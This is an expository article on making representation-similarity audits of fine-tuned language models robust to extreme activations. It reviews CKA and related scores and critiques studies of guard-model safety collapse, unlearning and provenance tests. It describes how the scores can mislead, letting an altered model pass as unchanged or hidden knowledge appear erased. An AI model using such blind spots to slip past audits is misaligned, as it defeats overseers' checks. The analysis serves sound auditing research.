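# Making representation similarity audits robust to a few extreme activations

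## The similarity scores and the vocabulary of robustness

Representation similarity measures how alike two neural networks are internally. At every layer, a network turns each input into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers run two networks on the same inputs, record the activations at a chosen layer of each, and summarize how similar they are in one score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) catalogue more than thirty such scores in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They distinguish these scores from functional similarity, which compares only outputs, because two models can give the same answers through different internal computations.

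One use of these scores is to check whether fine-tuning changed a model more than intended. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data. A similarity audit compares the fine-tuned model's activations with those of a reference model, normally the same model before fine-tuning. A low score suggests that the model's internals changed, and a score near 1 suggests that they are much the same.

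Most popular similarity scores are ratios of sums of squares or products, so a handful of inputs with very large activations can supply nearly all of each sum. The score then reflects almost only those inputs. Statisticians have had exact terms for this kind of fragility for decades, and these apply to similarity scores with one adjustment.

### Building the activation matrix

Every score is computed from two activation matrices, $X$ for the reference model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one. To build them, the auditor picks a layer, typically the output of one transformer block, and runs both models on a probe set, which is a fixed collection of inputs. Each row holds the activations for one datapoint, and each column holds one dimension of the layer's output. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ must come from the same input, so auditors feed both models fixed text. If each model wrote its own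 continuation, the texts would soon diverge and the rows would no longer match.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the layer produces a separate vector for each, so the auditor has to choose how to arrange these vectors into rows. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, faced the same choice with image networks, where a layer produces a vector at every pixel position. They could stack the positions as extra rows or lay them side by side as extra columns. Stacking suits a comparison of the same layer in two versions of one network, since every position in one has an exact partner in the other. A fine-tuning audit is that kind of comparison, so one row per token is legitimate, and 500 prompts of 40 tokens give 20,000 rows. The auditor can instead pool the vectors, by averaging those of each prompt or keeping only the last token's, which gives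 500 rows.

The pooling method, which turns token activations into rows, determines how extreme activations enter the comparison. In many language models the start token, the first token of a sequence, has a very large activation. With 500 prompts of 40 tokens each, using one row per token makes 500 of the 20,000 rows extreme, or 2.5 per cent. Averaging over each prompt's tokens leaves a fortieth of the start token's vector in every row, so no row stands out. Keeping only the last token excludes the start token's vector. Two auditors who use the same models, prompts and similarity score can therefore get different results because they pool differently.

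Most scores also need centring, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are already centred, and $n$ is the number of rows.

### Linear CKA, with a worked example

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, came into the study of neural networks with Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The idea is to avoid matching the dimensions of one model to those of the other. Instead, one takes the inner product of every pair of rows within each model, which gives two $n \times n$ tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine between these tables when one reads each of them as a single long vector:

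$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with large inner products in one model also have large inner products in the other.

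Take four inputs and a layer with two dimensions. In the reference model the inputs sit at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Fine-tuning doubles the first dimension and leaves the second as it was, so the points move to (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both sets already have column means of zero. The inner-product tables are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

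Multiplying the tables entry by entry and summing the products gives 20 for each row and 80 in all. The squared entries of $K$ sum to 32 and those of $L$ to 272. So CKA is $80/\sqrt{32 \times 272}$, or about 0.86.

Rotating the second set of points, or multiplying all of it by ten, leaves the score at 0.86. Stretching the first dimension further lowers the score slowly toward a limit of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. In a two-dimensional layer, even an extreme stretch of this kind therefore cannot produce a CKA that most people would call low.

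CKA owes much of its popularity to a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA and 1.4 per cent of the time with average canonical correlation, an older score. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers in small image networks, but not that it is reliable on probe sets in which a few rows are a hundred times longer than the others.

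### The other scores

Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of closeness, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K_{ij} = \exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One then centres the rows and columns of both tables and takes the cosine as before. The score is high when the same pairs of inputs are close together in both models, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between rows, so the score does not depend on the overall scale of the activations.

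Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* because nobody knew how to pair the units of a computational model with the channels of a brain recording. RSA avoids the pairing by listing, for each system, the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists, and it is high when inputs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

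An audit report that uses RSA is hard to interpret unless it states which distance was used and how the lists of distances were correlated. With Euclidean distance, rotations don't change the score, as with CKA. They can change it with correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two rows), because that distance subtracts each row's average over the dimensions, and rotation changes the average. To compare the lists, Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends ranks because researchers seldom have reason to expect a linear relation between the distances in two systems. That argument was based on how brain scanners distort signals and did not consider outliers.

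Orthogonal Procrustes works on the points directly. It rotates and reflects one cloud of points onto the other as well as possible, and measures what is left over:

$$\min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match, and it grows with the scale of the activations. To get a similarity between 0 and 1 one can use the cosine form, $\|X^\top Y\|_* / (\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$, which is high when a rotation and a rescaling bring the two clouds together.

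Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows far more freedom. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The pairs' correlations, called canonical correlations $\rho_i$, are the singular values of $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}X^\top Y(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}$, and the score is their average. The score is high when some linear map carries one model's activations onto the other's, even if that map enormously magnifies directions with tiny variance.

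Kornblith and colleagues prove that no score with CCA's invariance can distinguish two full-rank matrices once the layer has at least as many dimensions as the probe set has rows. Layers in large language models have thousands of dimensions, so CCA on a few hundred pooled prompts is useless. Raghu and colleagues proposed a variant called singular vector CCA, or SVCCA. It first discards the directions in which the activations barely vary, typically keeping enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains. The score is high when the main directions of variation in the two models line up.

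Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap discards distances and keeps only neighbourhoods. For each input $i$ one finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

It is high when inputs keep the same close neighbours, whatever happens to the layout at large.

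The scores differ widely on the four-point example, although the two models are the same throughout.

| Score | Changes to either model that leave it as it was | Value for the square and the stretched square |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.86 |
| RBF CKA, σ = median distance | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.86 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.65 |
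| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.87 |
| Procrustes, cosine form, after centring | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.95 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map, shift | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2, Euclidean | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1.00 |

This example contains no extreme points. A gap between 0.65 and 1.00 can arise just because the scores are insensitive to different changes, so a threshold such as "above 0.9 counts as unchanged" is meaningful only for a specific score.

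The middle column also matters because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, a score can never distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. Ignoring rotation makes sense for networks with unrelated starting weights, where the order and orientation of the dimensions are arbitrary. A fine-tuned model, however, inherits its coordinates from the reference model, so if fine-tuning rotated a layer, that would be a real change, and every score in the table would miss it.

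### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal components describe the shape of the cloud of rows. The first component is the direction in which the centred rows vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, proportional to the variance along it. The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an estimate of how many dimensions the variance is spread over:

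$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

PR is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. The square in the example has eigenvalues 4 and 4, so its PR is 2. The stretched version has eigenvalues 16 and 4, so its PR is 400/272, or about 1.5.

PR is useful here because linear CKA depends on the same eigenvalues. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as

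$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

where $u_i$ lists, at unit length, how far each input lies along component $i$ of the reference model, and $v_j$ does the same for the fine-tuned one. CKA is thus an average of how well the components agree, with the product of their eigenvalues as weights. A component with a tenth of the leading variance counts for little and one with a hundredth for practically nothing. When PR is close to 1 in both models, a single term survives, and the CKA of a layer with thousands of dimensions is in effect the squared correlation between two columns of numbers.

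### Extreme rows, columns and cells

"Outlier" can mean several things in an activation matrix, and the remedies differ. The table below shows one small matrix, with four inputs and three dimensions, made extreme in three ways.

| Input | Original | Extreme row | Extreme column | Extreme cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (1, **58**, 0) | (1, −2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (−1, **61**, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) |
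| 3 | (0, 0, −1) | (**40**, **−55**, **62**) | (0, **60**, −1) | (0, **60**, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, **61**, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

An extreme row is a datapoint whose activations are far larger than the rest. The bulk is all the other rows. A shared extreme is a row that is extreme in both models, and a one-sided extreme is extreme in only one.

An extreme column is a dimension with large values for every input. In this example the column is large but nearly constant, because it is the original second column plus 60. Centring removes the 60 and gives back the original matrix, so linear CKA does not change. Scores that compare the directions of uncentred rows do change. The cosine between inputs 1 and 2 is −0.55 in the original matrix and 0.999 with the extreme column, since both rows now point almost straight along the second dimension. A column that swings between 60 and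 −60 would be worse, because centring would not remove its large values. Deleting a few rows would not remove them either, since every row has one.

The extreme cell is the awkward case because a single entry of 60 makes both its row and its column extreme. Centring does not remove the problem. The column's mean is now 15, so centring moves the extreme entry to 45 and inputs 1, 2 and 4 from −2, 1 and 1 to −17, −14 and −14. The small differences among those three inputs now matter little. This one entry out of twelve reduces the participation ratio from 1.88 to 1.005, leaving the matrix with effectively one dimension instead of nearly two, and that dimension essentially separates input 3 from the others.

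### Breakdown point and influence function

Robust statistics studies how a small amount of arbitrary data can affect an estimate. *Is Distance Correlation Robust?* (Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) describes the field's two standard measures.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that must be replaced with arbitrary values to make an estimate useless. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202, and larger replacements raise it without limit. Because one observation is enough, the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$ for $n$ observations, which approaches zero as the data grow. The median stays at 3 even if both 4 and 5 become 1,000, but replacing a third number can make it arbitrarily large. Its breakdown point is therefore three in five for this list, and it approaches one half for long lists. No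 sensible estimate of a typical value can do better, since beyond one half the replacements outnumber the original data that remain.

The influence function measures sensitivity on a finer scale. Mix the data's distribution $F$ with a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of observations that all sit at one value $s$, and ask how fast the estimate $T$ moves per unit of share:

$$\mathrm{IF}(s) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_s\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

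where $\Delta_s$ puts all its weight on $s$. The mean of the mixture is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon s$, so the influence function of the mean is $s - \mu$. It has no upper limit: the further out the new data lie, the harder they pull. For the median it is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median $m$. The sign depends on which side $s$ lies, and the distance does not enter at all. Such an influence function is bounded.

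A bounded influence function does not guarantee a decent breakdown point. Leyder and colleagues show this for distance correlation, a relative of CKA that uses centred distances in place of inner products. Its influence function is bounded, and several earlier papers had described it as naturally robust. Yet replacing a single observation with one far enough out in both variables brings the score arbitrarily close to 1, even when the variables are independent. An observation at distance $s$ adds roughly $4s^2/n^2$ to the quantities inside the score. Dividing by the observation's share of the sample, $1/n$, gives $4s^2/n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows with $s$ held fixed. But an auditor has a fixed $n$, and then it grows without limit as $s$ increases. Anyone who presents a score as robust should be able to give both the bound on its influence function and its breakdown point.

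The mean breaks down when replaced rows can push it to infinity. A similarity score confined between 0 and 1 can't go to infinity, so it breaks down when replaced rows can drive it to either end of its range, whatever the bulk looks like. In an audit, a score driven to 1 lets a model with a thoroughly altered bulk pass as unchanged, while a score driven to 0 makes a harmless fine-tune look like damage. A score may need more replaced rows to fail in one direction than in the other, so it helps to state the breakdown point for each. The breakdown point is also a worst-case figure, which assumes that an adversary chooses the rows. A breakdown point of $1/n$ means that the score comes with no guarantee, but whether it misleads in a given audit depends on how large the extreme rows are.

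A similarity score is robust if a small fraction of arbitrary rows can move it only by a limited amount. The triplet index in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) has an explicit limit. It is the share of triplets of inputs for which both models agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. If 10 rows out of 1,000 are arbitrary, about 97 per cent of triplets contain none of them, so those rows can shift the index by at most 0.03, however large their activations. Soares and colleagues prove the limit relative to both the score on the clean rows alone and the score the full data would have had without corruption. Auditors will mostly want the comparison with the clean rows, because an extreme row in a language model is usually a true output of that model and has no uncorrupted version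 to recover.

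## What audits of fine-tuned models conclude from similarity scores

Auditors use similarity scores to support six kinds of claim about a fine-tuned model. An error undermines a claim only when it makes the score support the claim more strongly, so whether the concern is a score that is too high or too low depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Dangerous error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
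| Safety structure was lost | low score on safety prompts | too low | a harmless fine-tune looks like damage |
| The change is confined to these layers | low score in those layers, high score elsewhere | too high elsewhere | changes in other layers go unnoticed |
| The unlearned knowledge is gone | low score on the data to forget | too low | hidden knowledge passes as erased |
| The unlearned knowledge is only hidden | high score on the data to forget | too high | real erasure looks like a failure |
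| This model derives from that one | high score | too high | an independent developer faces a false accusation |
| The model is essentially unchanged | high score | too high | an altered model passes the audit |

Extreme rows can cause either error. As a rule, shared extremes raise a score and one-sided extremes lower it.

### Lost safety structure

A guard model is a language model that screens the inputs to another AI system and flags or refuses harmful ones. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data can break a guard model. They fine-tuned three guard models, each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers. They then counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching the outputs for keywords, and compared last-token activations before and after fine-tuning.

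| Measure (before → after) | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Outputs neither refusing nor complying | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between harmful and benign means | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Cosine with original activations | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.12 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
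| Linear CKA with original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroyed Granite Guardian's boundary between harmful and benign prompts, and that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour better than measures of how far the activations moved. The Fisher score is the distance between the means of the two classes divided by the spread within them.

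The other two models give that second conclusion little support. LlamaGuard and WildGuard have the same CKA, but after fine-tuning LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three and WildGuard's fell from seven to one. These counts are tiny, and each prompt is worth five percentage points. Four larger benchmarks give better evidence of WildGuard's decline, with attacks succeeding 9.2 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 17.1 per cent after. Its Fisher score, the ratio of the distance between class means to the spread within classes, nevertheless rose, because the distance fell by 28 per cent and the spread by about 31 per cent.

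Granite Guardian's result is more extreme, with four scores of exactly 0. A collapsed representation could produce these zeros, but so could a failed measurement. For example, every entry of the fine-tuned activation matrix could be zero, perhaps because software replaced invalid numbers after an overflow. The class means would then be identical, so the distance between them and the Fisher score would be 0. CKA and the cosine would be 0/0, and code that adds a tiny constant to the denominator would return 0 for both.

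Zeroed activations could also explain a high share of change in safety-related directions. Hossain and colleagues extracted a "safety subspace" of 32 directions from the original model's activations on harmful and benign prompts. They report that 77 per cent of Granite Guardian's activation change lay inside this subspace, and take this as confirmation that fine-tuning overwrites safety directions in particular. But if the new activations are all zero, the change is the original activations with the sign reversed, so the 77 per cent would measure only how much of the original activations lay in the subspace and would give no information about fine-tuning.

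An extreme row is a much poorer explanation. A one-sided extreme could bring CKA close to 0, but it would also pull one class mean away from the other, and here the means coincide. Hossain and colleagues do not discuss extreme activations or report the lengths of the rows, which would have settled the matter. The behavioural finding, a drop from 17 refusals out of 20 to none, holds either way. It is unclear whether fine-tuning removed safety structure specifically or broke the whole model, though the incoherent outputs they describe suggest the latter.

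Another weakness is that the probe set repeats prompts. Hossain and colleagues filled its 80 slots from 38 harmful and 20 benign prompts, repeating some, and computed CKA on 64 of the 80. A random draw of 64 would contain only about 50 different prompts. A repeated prompt counts twice in every sum, and if its row is extreme, deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

### Changes confined to certain layers

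Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* that fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, code and problem-solving can make a model more likely to fulfil harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 reasoning examples. The rate of harmful answers on a benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in the smaller model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent in the larger. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in models from two other families.

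To find the layers responsible, they compared each model with its original on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the last token of each. At every layer they divided one CKA distance by the other:

$$r = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the activations changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In the 3B model, the ratio peaks at 2.27 in layer 23, but it is nearly as high in layer 2 (2.17), where the activations barely changed. Zhu and colleagues had to dismiss the early layers as noise because small perturbations can change the ratio a lot there. The last two columns below show the ratio after shifting the CKA on harmless prompts by 0.003.

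| Layer | Distance, harmful | Distance, harmless | Ratio | Ratio if harmless distance is 0.003 smaller | Ratio if it is 0.003 larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The result at layer 23 holds up under small errors of this kind, but not necessarily under an extreme row. If one harmless prompt had a very large activation in both models, it could raise the harmless CKA from 0.92 to, for example, 0.96. The ratio would then double to 4.5 without any change in the harmful prompts. The same kind of row among the harmful prompts would instead shrink the ratio and hide a real effect.

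Choosing which small distances to ignore also takes judgement. In the 7B model, Zhu and colleagues locate the safety-specific change in layers 15 to 19, where the ratio runs from 1.25 to 1.50. Layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, higher than layer 19's, but Zhu and colleagues set them aside because their distances on harmful prompts are only 0.059 to 0.087. Yet they count layer 19 of the 3B model as relevant to safety with a distance of 0.063. The two models may need different cutoffs, but cutoffs stated in advance would be more convincing.

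Zhu and colleagues also ran a better test of localization than the ratio. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a "safety direction", which separates refusing from complying, and applied it only in the layers they had picked out. The CKA peak was a good guide in the 7B model, where the penalty reduced harmful answers from 25.3 to 11.3 per cent. It was too narrow in the 3B model, where penalizing the peak layers, 20 to 26, reduced harmful answers only from 20.3 to 18.7 per cent. Reducing them to 10.0 per cent required penalizing layers 19 to 32, which is 14 of the model's 36 layers.

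An older study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), checked a similar claim with a second method. It compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model. The copies did equally well on their training task, but some failed on a harder variant of it. CKA separated the ten best copies from the ten worst only in the later layers, and so did stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers and measures the loss of accuracy. Accuracy counts every input once, however large its activations, so a few extreme rows cannot dominate it as they can dominate CKA. The agreement between the two methods is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between CKA and a second similarity score would have been.

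### Unlearned knowledge, gone or hidden

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. A model that no longer answers questions about the data may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. To distinguish these cases, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, briefly retrained unlearned models and checked what knowledge returned.

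In one experiment, Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, received 100 successive unlearning requests at three learning rates. The method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget. Accuracy on that data started at 78.9 per cent.

| Learning rate | After unlearning | After retraining on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
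| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Accuracy collapsed in all three cases, so it could not predict which models would recover. CKA was more informative, staying high or recovering at the two lower rates and remaining low at the highest. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret a CKA near 1 as a sign of reversible forgetting, and a persistently low one as a sign of irreversible damage.

In most audits a low similarity score signals a problem, but someone who wants to certify that knowledge has been erased hopes for one. A one-sided extreme activation that lowers CKA would make hidden knowledge appear erased. For dangerous knowledge, that is a worse error than making erased knowledge appear to remain. Even without such an extreme, a low score doesn't distinguish erasure from general damage to the model. At the highest learning rate, accuracy on the data that the model was supposed to retain also fell from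 65.5 per cent to zero.

Xu and colleagues supplement CKA with other measures, including the cosine between the first principal components before and after unlearning. This cosine is weaker corroboration than it seems, because an extreme row shared by both models can determine the first principal component of each, which would push both the cosine and CKA towards 1. Retraining provides independent evidence because it tests what the model can do.

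Even the result of a retraining test depends on the data used. Xu and colleagues found that one unlearning method cut accuracy on the data to be forgotten to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent, so the forgetting looked irreversible. However, they did not retrain on the forgotten data in that test, and in their main experiments a tenth of that data was enough to restore performance. They conclude that no single metric is enough to certify durable unlearning, and recommend combining behavioural tests, retraining tests and internal measures.

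### One model derived from another

Developers sometimes release a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model as their own work. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting this with linear CKA on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 on average against the original, and unrelated models scored 0.222. The paper grouped scores into bands with limits at 0.5 and 0.8.

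The gap narrowed sharply when others applied the test to newer models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models and compared all 14 with each other, again using 200 TruthfulQA questions, the last token and layer 18. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. This is partly because standard CKA is biased upwards when a matrix has few rows and many dimensions, but correcting for the bias did not separate related from unrelated pairs.

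| Test | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.997 | 0.222 |
| Tang and colleagues, standard CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, bias corrected | 0.801 | 0.646 |

These are averages, and the ranges in the second and third rows overlap. After the correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored as more similar to Qwen2.5-7B, which it does not derive from, than to its instruction-tuned version (0.685 against 0.674). Auditors who relied on this score would sometimes wrongly conclude that one model derives from another.

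Tang and colleagues suspect that training makes unrelated models alike. When they reset the weights of the seven base models to random values, the average corrected similarity across all layers fell from 0.69 to 0.46. The drop fits their explanation, but it could also occur if the same few questions produce very large activations in all trained models, which would raise the score for every pair. Removing the longest rows and scoring again would help distinguish the two explanations.

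*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a reproduction of the same test that divides each column by its standard deviation before computing CKA. With this step, Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.816 against its own instruction-tuned version, just inside the top band. Across 22 suspect models, the test ranked the true source first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. Dividing by the standard deviation controls extreme columns but not extreme rows. With 200 rows, a single row that is extreme in every column can still account for 99.5 per cent of each column's sum of squares.

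### A model that is essentially unchanged

Fine-tuning should not affect the result of a provenance test, and Zhang and colleagues show that CKA can remain high even after extensive fine-tuning. Llemma-7B is a mathematics model made by training a descendant of Llama-2-7B on up to 700 billion tokens in all, about a third as many as Llama-2's original training used. Its CKA with Llama-2-7B is 0.9962. A finance model trained on only 5 million tokens scores 0.9950, almost the same, although the amount of fine-tuning differs by a factor of more than 100,000. This insensitivity is useful in a provenance test, but it also means that a CKA of 0.99 is not enough to show that a model is unchanged.

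Guard models also show that behaviour can change despite a high similarity score. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned Granite Guardian with a penalty that protects its safety subspace, and reported a CKA of 0.98 with the original. They describe the organization of its activations as almost perfectly preserved. But refusals fell from 17 prompts to 15, and harmful answers rose from zero to one. The cosine between old and new activations was only 0.58. A shift common to all prompts could explain the low cosine and high CKA, because centring removes such a shift before CKA is computed. Whether the shift matters depends on how later layers use it, which CKA does not measure.

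Direct measures of representation distance can also miss a loss of safety. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, found that a model's safety can collapse while its representation drift stays nearly constant in size. Behaviour is more direct evidence of safety. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure safety drift as the fall in the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks. They report refusals of harmless prompts separately, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safest, and they warn against treating a high refusal rate alone as certification.

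### What to fix before scoring

The audits above leave open some choices that could reverse their conclusions. An auditor should therefore write down the claim, the probe set, the token positions, the layers and the threshold before computing any score.

An audit should state its claim first, because the claim determines which error to guard against. "Fine-tuning did not weaken refusals of harmful requests" is a better claim than "the model is unchanged" because it specifies the relevant prompts and the behaviour that would contradict it.

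The probe set should consist of different prompts from the domain that the claim is about. Its content can matter as much as its size. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.8 between derived and unrelated models on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. They recommend TruthfulQA for its wider gap, which is reasonable when developing a test, but an auditor who tried several probe sets and reported the most favourable one would overstate the evidence.

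The guard-model, reasoning and provenance studies all used the last token position. This keeps the start token out of the matrix but limits the conclusion to that position. Zhu and colleagues repeated their diagnostics at a second position and reached the same qualitative conclusions. Other audits could add this check with little extra work.

Audits also need a rule for choosing layers. Zhu and colleagues had 36 ratios to choose from in the 3B model, and the largest of 36 noisy numbers will look impressive even if there was no real effect. Fixing a single layer number avoids this problem but creates another when the models differ in depth. Layer 18 is almost two-thirds of the way through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B but less than two-fifths of the way through the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The depths match within a fine-tuning audit, so the simplest rule is to report every layer and state in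 advance which ones the claim depends on.

The threshold is the hardest setting to reuse from earlier work. A limit of 0.5 worked for Llama-2-7B and related models, but it did not rule out any of the unrelated pairs among the newer models. An auditor can set a better threshold by scoring pairs for which the answer is already known, using the same score, preprocessing, layer and number of prompts as in the audit. These pairs should include fine-tunes found harmless in behavioural tests if the claim is about damage, and independently trained models of the same generation if it is about derivation.

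## Where extreme activations arise and how to screen for them

Extreme activations in language models often occur in predictable places. The largest are single values, usually at the first token of a text. A few dimensions also have large values for almost every token. An auditor can find both with quick calculations on the activation matrix before computing any similarity score.

### Massive activations

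Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named and described the first kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median for the same text and layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600.

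These four extreme cells lie where two rows cross two columns. The columns are dimensions 1415 and 2533, whatever the text, and the rows are the start token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the start token has massive activations. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

The values of extreme activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The start-token rows of 500 different prompts are therefore nearly identical, and they all stretch the cloud of points in the same direction.

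Extreme activations persist through a model's middle layers, so choosing one of those layers does not avoid them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through seven models. One or two early layers add them, the layers between pass them along almost unchanged, and one or more late layers cancel them by adding nearly the opposite values.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers that add the large values | Layers that cancel them |
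|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that the values emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

### Why the start token is extreme

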